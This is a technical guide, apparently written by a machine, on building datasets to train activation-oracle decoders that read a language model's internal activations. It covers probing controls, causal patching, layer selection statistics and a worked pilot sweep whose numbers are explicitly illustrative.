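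The decoder shouldn't be able to tell from the question alone when to abstain. If every question about favourite foods is labelled "cannot be determined", the decoder will learn to refuse questions about food. The builder can avoid this by pairing the same question with some captures that contain the answer and some that don't. In the pirate prompt, "How will the assistant speak?" has a clear answer at "pirate" but no recoverable answer at "Imagine". The "cannot be determined" label is certain to be correct at "Imagine" because causal attention prevents that activation from depending on later tokens.

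Captures from later positions are harder to label, because the text contains the answer but the activation may not. If a weak reader fails to recover the answer and the builder labels it "cannot be determined", the decoder may learn to refuse questions it could have answered. For example, labels based on an untrained patch would have been wrong for many of the currency questions that LatentQA's decoder could answer. It is safer to use the label only when causal attention prevents the activation from containing the answer, and to drop uncertain cases.

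### Training on the target model's own text

Activation oracles spend much of their training predicting text near the captured tokens. If a person wrote the text, the continuation depends on that person's choices, which the target model can only estimate. Let $r$ be the true distribution of the next token and $m$ the target's prediction. A decoder that reads the target's prediction perfectly and repeats it has an expected loss of

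$$H(r) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r \,\|\, m)$$

If the target wrote the text by sampling from its own unmodified predictions, $r$ equals $m$ and the second term is zero, so the remaining uncertainty comes only from sampling. Training on this on-policy text rewards the decoder for reading what the target was about to write rather than for correcting the target's predictions.

Bauer and colleagues tested this by replacing web text with Qwen3-8B's own reasoning and keeping the rest of the training the same. Over three runs, the AObench score rose from 0.244 to 0.274, less than half the gain from the new questions. They call the improvement small and say their reasoning data was disproportionately mathematics, which may have limited it. On-policy text is still a sensible default for questions about what the target will do, because its continuation is evidence of the target's behaviour rather than another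 author's.

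## Running a pilot sweep before building the dataset

A pilot can test capture points on a few thousand examples before you build a dataset of a million. The procedure below uses one invented dataset throughout, and all results for it are made up for illustration.

Suppose a small team studies a target model with 36 layers and activation vectors of 4,096 numbers. The team wants to train a decoder to answer questions about three things: the topic of a passage, a persona assigned in a hidden system prompt, and the birthplace of a person named in a sentence. Each kind of question has ten equally common answers, so guessing scores 10%.

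### Writing down when each answer becomes fixed

| Question | The answer becomes fixed at | Positions to test |
|---|---|---|
| What is the passage about? | the end of the passage | its last word; the final full stop; the marker that opens the assistant's turn |
| Which persona does the assistant have? | the persona's name in the system prompt | the middle of the user message; its last word; the opening marker |
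| In which country was this person born? | the last token of the person's name | that token; the token after it; the end of the sentence |

The labels also have to be true of the target model. The team prompts the model in ordinary text for each person's birthplace and drops the people whose birthplace it gets wrong. The team also samples the model's replies and drops the dialogues in which they don't match its persona.

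Capturing activations at the token just before the persona's name takes almost no extra work and can expose mistakes in the code. If all ten personas take the same article, no probe can do better than guessing at that position. If one scores 30% there, something is wrong, perhaps token indices that are off by one.

### Picking the cells and splitting the data

The team tests layers 5, 12, 18, 22 and 27, which are at 14%, 33%, 50%, 61% and 75% depth. Layer 5 is included because representations of names can form in early layers, and two of the others fall in the range where trained decoders have done best. Five layers and three token positions give 15 combinations for each kind of question. One run of the target model on a text produces the vectors for all 15.

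For each kind, the team collects 1,650 texts. It trains probes on 400, compares cells on another 250 (the validation set) and keeps the remaining 1,000 for a final test.

The split has to keep related examples on the same side. If sentences about Marie Curie are in both the training and validation sets, a probe can learn to associate her name with Poland and appear to be reading her birthplace. Li and colleagues avoided this by training their probes on 160 invented people and testing them on 40 others. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, probes identified secret words almost perfectly, but examples from the same fine-tuned models appeared on both sides of the split. The paper warns that the probes may have detected which model an example came from rather than the word itself.

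### Training the probes

These are illustrative validation accuracies, in percent, at the best position for each kind of question:

| Question and position | Layer 5 | Layer 12 | Layer 18 | Layer 22 | Layer 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic, final full stop | 62 | 78 | 84 | 83 | 81 |
| Persona, opening marker | 14 | 41 | 66 | 74 | 70 |
| Birthplace, last token of the name | 38 | 64 | 61 | 55 | 43 |

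With 400 examples of 4,096 numbers each, a linear probe can usually fit any labels perfectly, including random ones. Training accuracy would therefore be useless here, so the team penalises large weights and looks only at validation scores. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) notes that larger probes need more data and may learn the task themselves, so a linear probe is the sensible choice for a few hundred examples.

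### What shuffled labels can reveal

A control task measures how well a probe does when the labels are random. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the idea in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using part-of-speech tags and ELMo, an early language model. They gave each distinct word one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. A probe can solve this task only by memorising which word has which tag. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

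| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The larger probe gained 0.1 points of accuracy but lost most of its selectivity. Accuracy and selectivity also ranked two layers in opposite order, which matters when a sweep compares layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, so the probe may have relied on it more there.

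The random labels in a control task have to be assigned to something that recurs across examples, a requirement that *Understanding AI from the Inside* omits when it describes the task simply as random labels for inputs. In the pilot, the team assigns each person a random country and uses it as the label for every sentence about that person. If the same people were in both the training and validation sets, the control probe might score 50%, and the team would know that memorised names could explain much of the real probe's score. If no person is in both sets, the control probe should score about 10%.

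Topics are harder to control for, because each passage occurs only once. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that control tasks suit properties of words and that it is less clear how to apply them to sentences. A probe trained on shuffled topics can't memorise anything that helps on new passages, so a control score near 10% proves little, though a higher score does reveal duplicate passages. Repeating the shuffle, as *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) did ten times, also shows how much chance scores vary. At 10% accuracy on 250 examples, the standard error is 1.9 points, so the persona score of 14% at layer 5 is barely distinguishable from guessing.

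For personas, the team can shuffle labels among dialogues that share the same user message. If the pirate persona mostly gets questions about ships, a probe can predict the persona from the message alone. The shuffle keeps that association and removes all others, so the control score shows how well the message alone predicts the persona. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used a similar control for position in a chain of thought. Its probes predicted whether patching in a vector would succeed, and patching succeeded more often with vectors from early in the chain. Shuffling labels within each position lowered the ROC AUC by an average of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model, so position alone did not explain the probes' performance.

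#### Objections to control tasks

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the distinction between a probe that reads a property and one that learns the task. They argue that the most accurate probe gives the best estimate of how much information a vector contains, however complex the probe is. Instead of using random labels as a control, they compare the vector with a stripped-down version of itself, such as one that keeps only the word's identity. For parts of speech, BERT provided more information than this control in only five of eleven languages.

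*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether control accuracy measures the probe alone. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective probe tested, although the paper's other evidence suggested the opposite. The representation can also make random labels easier or harder to learn. The choice of control may matter less in practice than the dispute suggests. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) found that selectivity and Pimentel and colleagues' measure have very similar errors when both use cross-entropy, so they should favour similar probes.

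A dataset builder has less reason than a linguist to prefer weak probes, since the decoder will be far more powerful than any of them. The comparison with a stripped-down vector is still useful. The last token of a surname can be an ending such as "-sson", which suggests Sweden before the target model has computed anything. If a probe on the token's embedding names the right country 27% of the time (again an illustrative figure), the 64% at layer 12 should be compared with 27% rather than 10%.

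### Training small decoders on the best cells

The team keeps the two best cells for each kind of question and trains a decoder on each cell with three random seeds, for a total of 18 runs. Each run uses about 100,000 examples, mostly context prediction, with new questions of the three kinds making up the rest. Karvonen and colleagues needed about ten GPU-hours for a million examples on a model of this size, so the 18 runs should take roughly 18 GPU-hours.

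Short runs are probably enough to compare cells. Bauer and colleagues saw most of the improvement on their tests after 10% of training. They put that at about 200,000 tokens, but 10% of their 50-million-token runs would be 5 million, so the team should plot its own learning curve before relying on the figure. They also found that training on one task after another made the oracle forget the earlier ones, which is a reason to shuffle the three kinds together.

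The probe scores provide a target for the decoders. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles trained on a set of narrow tasks consistently matched linear probes but never clearly beat them. If a probe scores 74% in a cell and the decoder scores 30%, the team should look for a fault in the decoder's training before rejecting the cell. The team still needs to test the decoders, because an oracle can fail to name a concept that probes detect inside it.

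### Checking where the answers come from

The next table shows illustrative results for the best cell of each kind. All figures are percentages.

| Check | Topic | Persona | Birthplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder with the captured activation | 82 | 71 | 57 |
| Decoder trained without activations | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| Text-only model, system prompt hidden | 90 | 12 | 63 |
| Swapped activation: answer matches the donor | 81 | 70 | 56 |
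| Swapped activation: answer matches the original example | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The no-activation control measures how well a decoder can answer from the question alone. Removing the vectors from a trained decoder is quick, but the decoder never saw such inputs in training, so it may do worse than the question alone allows. Training a second decoder without activations gives a fairer baseline. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* recommends a no-activation test as a standard check. One published oracle scored 60% on yes/no questions without activations, which shows why the check is needed.

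Failure usually means that the decoder can answer from the question alone. Suppose the team's first draft had asked "In which country was Marie Curie born?" The decoder without activations might have scored 55%, almost as much as the one with them, because it had learned facts about Marie Curie in training. Replacing her name with "this person" brings that score down to 10%.

The text-only baseline answers from the text up to the capture point. The team should train it on the same questions, so that it learns to answer as briefly as the decoder, and should hide from it whatever the capture masks, here the system prompt. The persona result then looks good, because the baseline scores only 12% from the user's message alone. With the system prompt visible, the baseline would score close to 100%, but that comparison would test whether the decoder offers anything to someone who can read the whole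 conversation. Bauer and colleagues trained a text-only model on everything before the capture point and found that it did about as well as their oracle, but they were too unsure of the run to treat it as strong evidence.

The text-only model beats the decoder on topics and birthplaces, so text inversion could explain both of the decoder's scores. That is a problem if the birthplace questions are meant to reveal facts stored in the target model. Li and colleagues suggest using cases where the target and the decoder would give different answers from the same text. The team could fine-tune a copy of the target on invented people's birthplaces and test whether the decoder can name those places.

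In the swap, the decoder gets the question from one example and the activation from another, the donor, which has a different correct answer. A decoder that reads activations gives the donor's answer. If it keeps giving the original example's answer, it is using the question instead. With "Marie Curie" in the question, the decoder would have kept answering "Poland" whichever donor was used.

An ordinary swap can't detect text inversion, because a decoder that rebuilds the donor's text also gives the donor's answer. A stricter test swaps between two dialogues that have the same user message but different personas, so the captured tokens are identical. Another option is to edit the text. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that an oracle did fairly well at explaining why a model revises its reasoning, but an edit experiment suggested that its correct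 answers mostly restated nearby keywords.

### Testing whether the target model uses the information

None of these checks shows that the target model relies on what the decoder reads. Belinkov calls this a main limitation of probing. He describes experiments in which some property never varied in the training data, so the models had no use for it, yet probes could still learn to predict it from the models' vectors.

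Causal patching tests this directly. The team runs the same user message under a pirate prompt and a nurse prompt, copies the nurse run's layer-22 vector at the opening marker into the pirate run, and lets the model reply. If the reply sounds like a nurse's, that vector influences the persona. As a control, the team patches in a vector from another pirate dialogue, which should not change the persona.

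Suppose patching the marker changes the persona in only 6% of replies. The model may still use the persona, because later tokens can attend directly to the system prompt, bypassing the patched position. Patching the whole user message along with the marker would test more of the routes by which the persona could affect the reply. The team can keep the question "Which persona does the assistant have?", because the decoder answers it correctly and the sampled replies confirm the labels, but it shouldn't claim that the vector at the marker causes the persona.

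### Selection error and the final test

The best validation score in a sweep is usually too high, because choosing the maximum favours cells that got lucky. The standard error of an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ examples is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{250}} \approx 2.5 \text{ points}$$

for 80% accuracy on 250 examples. Suppose all 36 layers are equally good and their errors are independent. The highest of 36 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.1 standard deviations above the mean, so the best layer would look about 5 points better than it is. With 15 cells, the excess would be about 4 points.

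Real errors are correlated, because neighbouring layers have similar vectors and every cell is tested on the same 250 examples. If the errors of every pair of layers had a correlation of 0.75, the excess would halve to about 2.7 points, which is still larger than many of the differences a sweep is meant to detect.

*The Layer Mystery of VLA* (2026) swept every language layer of three robot-control models, with three seeds per layer, and used the same evaluations to choose the best layer and to report its score. It acknowledges that the maximum is therefore a biased estimate. The pilot avoids this by using its 1,000 reserved examples only after all choices are final. Choosing between question wordings can introduce the same bias. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two versions of each question for their secret-keeping tests and used separate validation prompts to choose between them.

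Asking about the same text in another wording adds less information than asking about a new text, because a difficult text tends to be difficult in every wording. Karvonen and colleagues tested 250 texts per classification task with three wordings each, and those 750 answers are less informative than answers about 750 separate texts would be.

Two cells tested on the same examples call for a paired comparison. Li and colleagues used McNemar's test, which considers only the examples that exactly one method gets right. Suppose the persona decoder scores 71% at layer 22 and 66% at layer 27, with 24 dialogues that only the first gets right and 12 that only the second does. The test statistic is

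$$\frac{(24-12)^2}{24+12} = 4$$

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.046. If the team makes one such comparison for each kind of question, the Bonferroni correction lowers the usual threshold of 0.05 to 0.017. A lead of almost 5 points is then inconclusive, and the team can choose whichever layer is more convenient.

### Choosing a capture point for each kind of question

The final test should include new question wordings, and also a layer and positions that the decoder never trained on. A sharp drop one token away from the trained position means that the decoder has learned a single spot, and that the full dataset should vary the position. These are the team's illustrative choices:

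| Question | Layer | Positions | Final test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 22 | any of the last five tokens of the passage, or the opening marker | 80% |
| Persona | 22 | the opening marker, or one of the last tokens of the user message | 68% |
| Birthplace | 12 | the last token of the name | 55% |

Layer 18 worked as well as layer 22 for topics, but using layer 22 for two kinds of question keeps the dataset simpler. Birthplace questions use layer 12 because the probe scored 9 points lower at layer 22. The decoder's prompt states the layer, so one decoder can train on activations from both layers.

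The team could also avoid choosing a layer. The recipe in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) inserts activations from every layer of the target model into the corresponding layer of the decoder. The team would still have to choose positions, and would need 36 vectors for each position, one per layer.

### Storage

The pilot produces 15 vectors for each of 4,950 texts, which total about 0.6 GB and are easy to store. A full dataset of a million 50-token examples needs about 410 GB per layer ($10^6 \times 50 \times 4{,}096 \times 2$ bytes), or about 2 TB for five layers and nearly 15 TB for all 36. Karvonen and colleagues call such storage requirements "prohibitive", which is why they compute activations during training.

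### What to record with each example

If nobody stores the activations, the only way to reproduce them is to repeat the capture exactly. Each example should therefore include these details:

| Record | Illustrative entry | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | exact weights, any adapter, 16-bit precision | an updated or compressed model gives different vectors |
| Layer numbering | 22, counting from zero | someone who counts from one captures the layer below |
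| Hook site (the point in the code where the software copies the vector) | residual stream after the layer's output | a copy taken before the layer lacks that layer's contribution |
| Token indices | position 41, with the token's text | a change in the tokenizer shifts every position |
| Chat template | full text with all markers | an added marker or default system prompt changes later vectors |
| Pooling | none | a mean and a single vector have the same shape |
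| Normalisation | none at capture; rescaled at injection | someone may rescale twice, or lose the original length |

Inconsistencies in published papers show why these details belong in the data as well as in the description. Karvonen and colleagues use "layer 1" for what Bauer and colleagues, describing the same method, call the second layer, while *The Layer Mystery of VLA* numbers layers from one. For context prediction, the main text of Karvonen and colleagues' paper gives a window of 1 to 20 tokens, but the appendix gives 1 to 50. A record of the token indices in each example would show which one they used.
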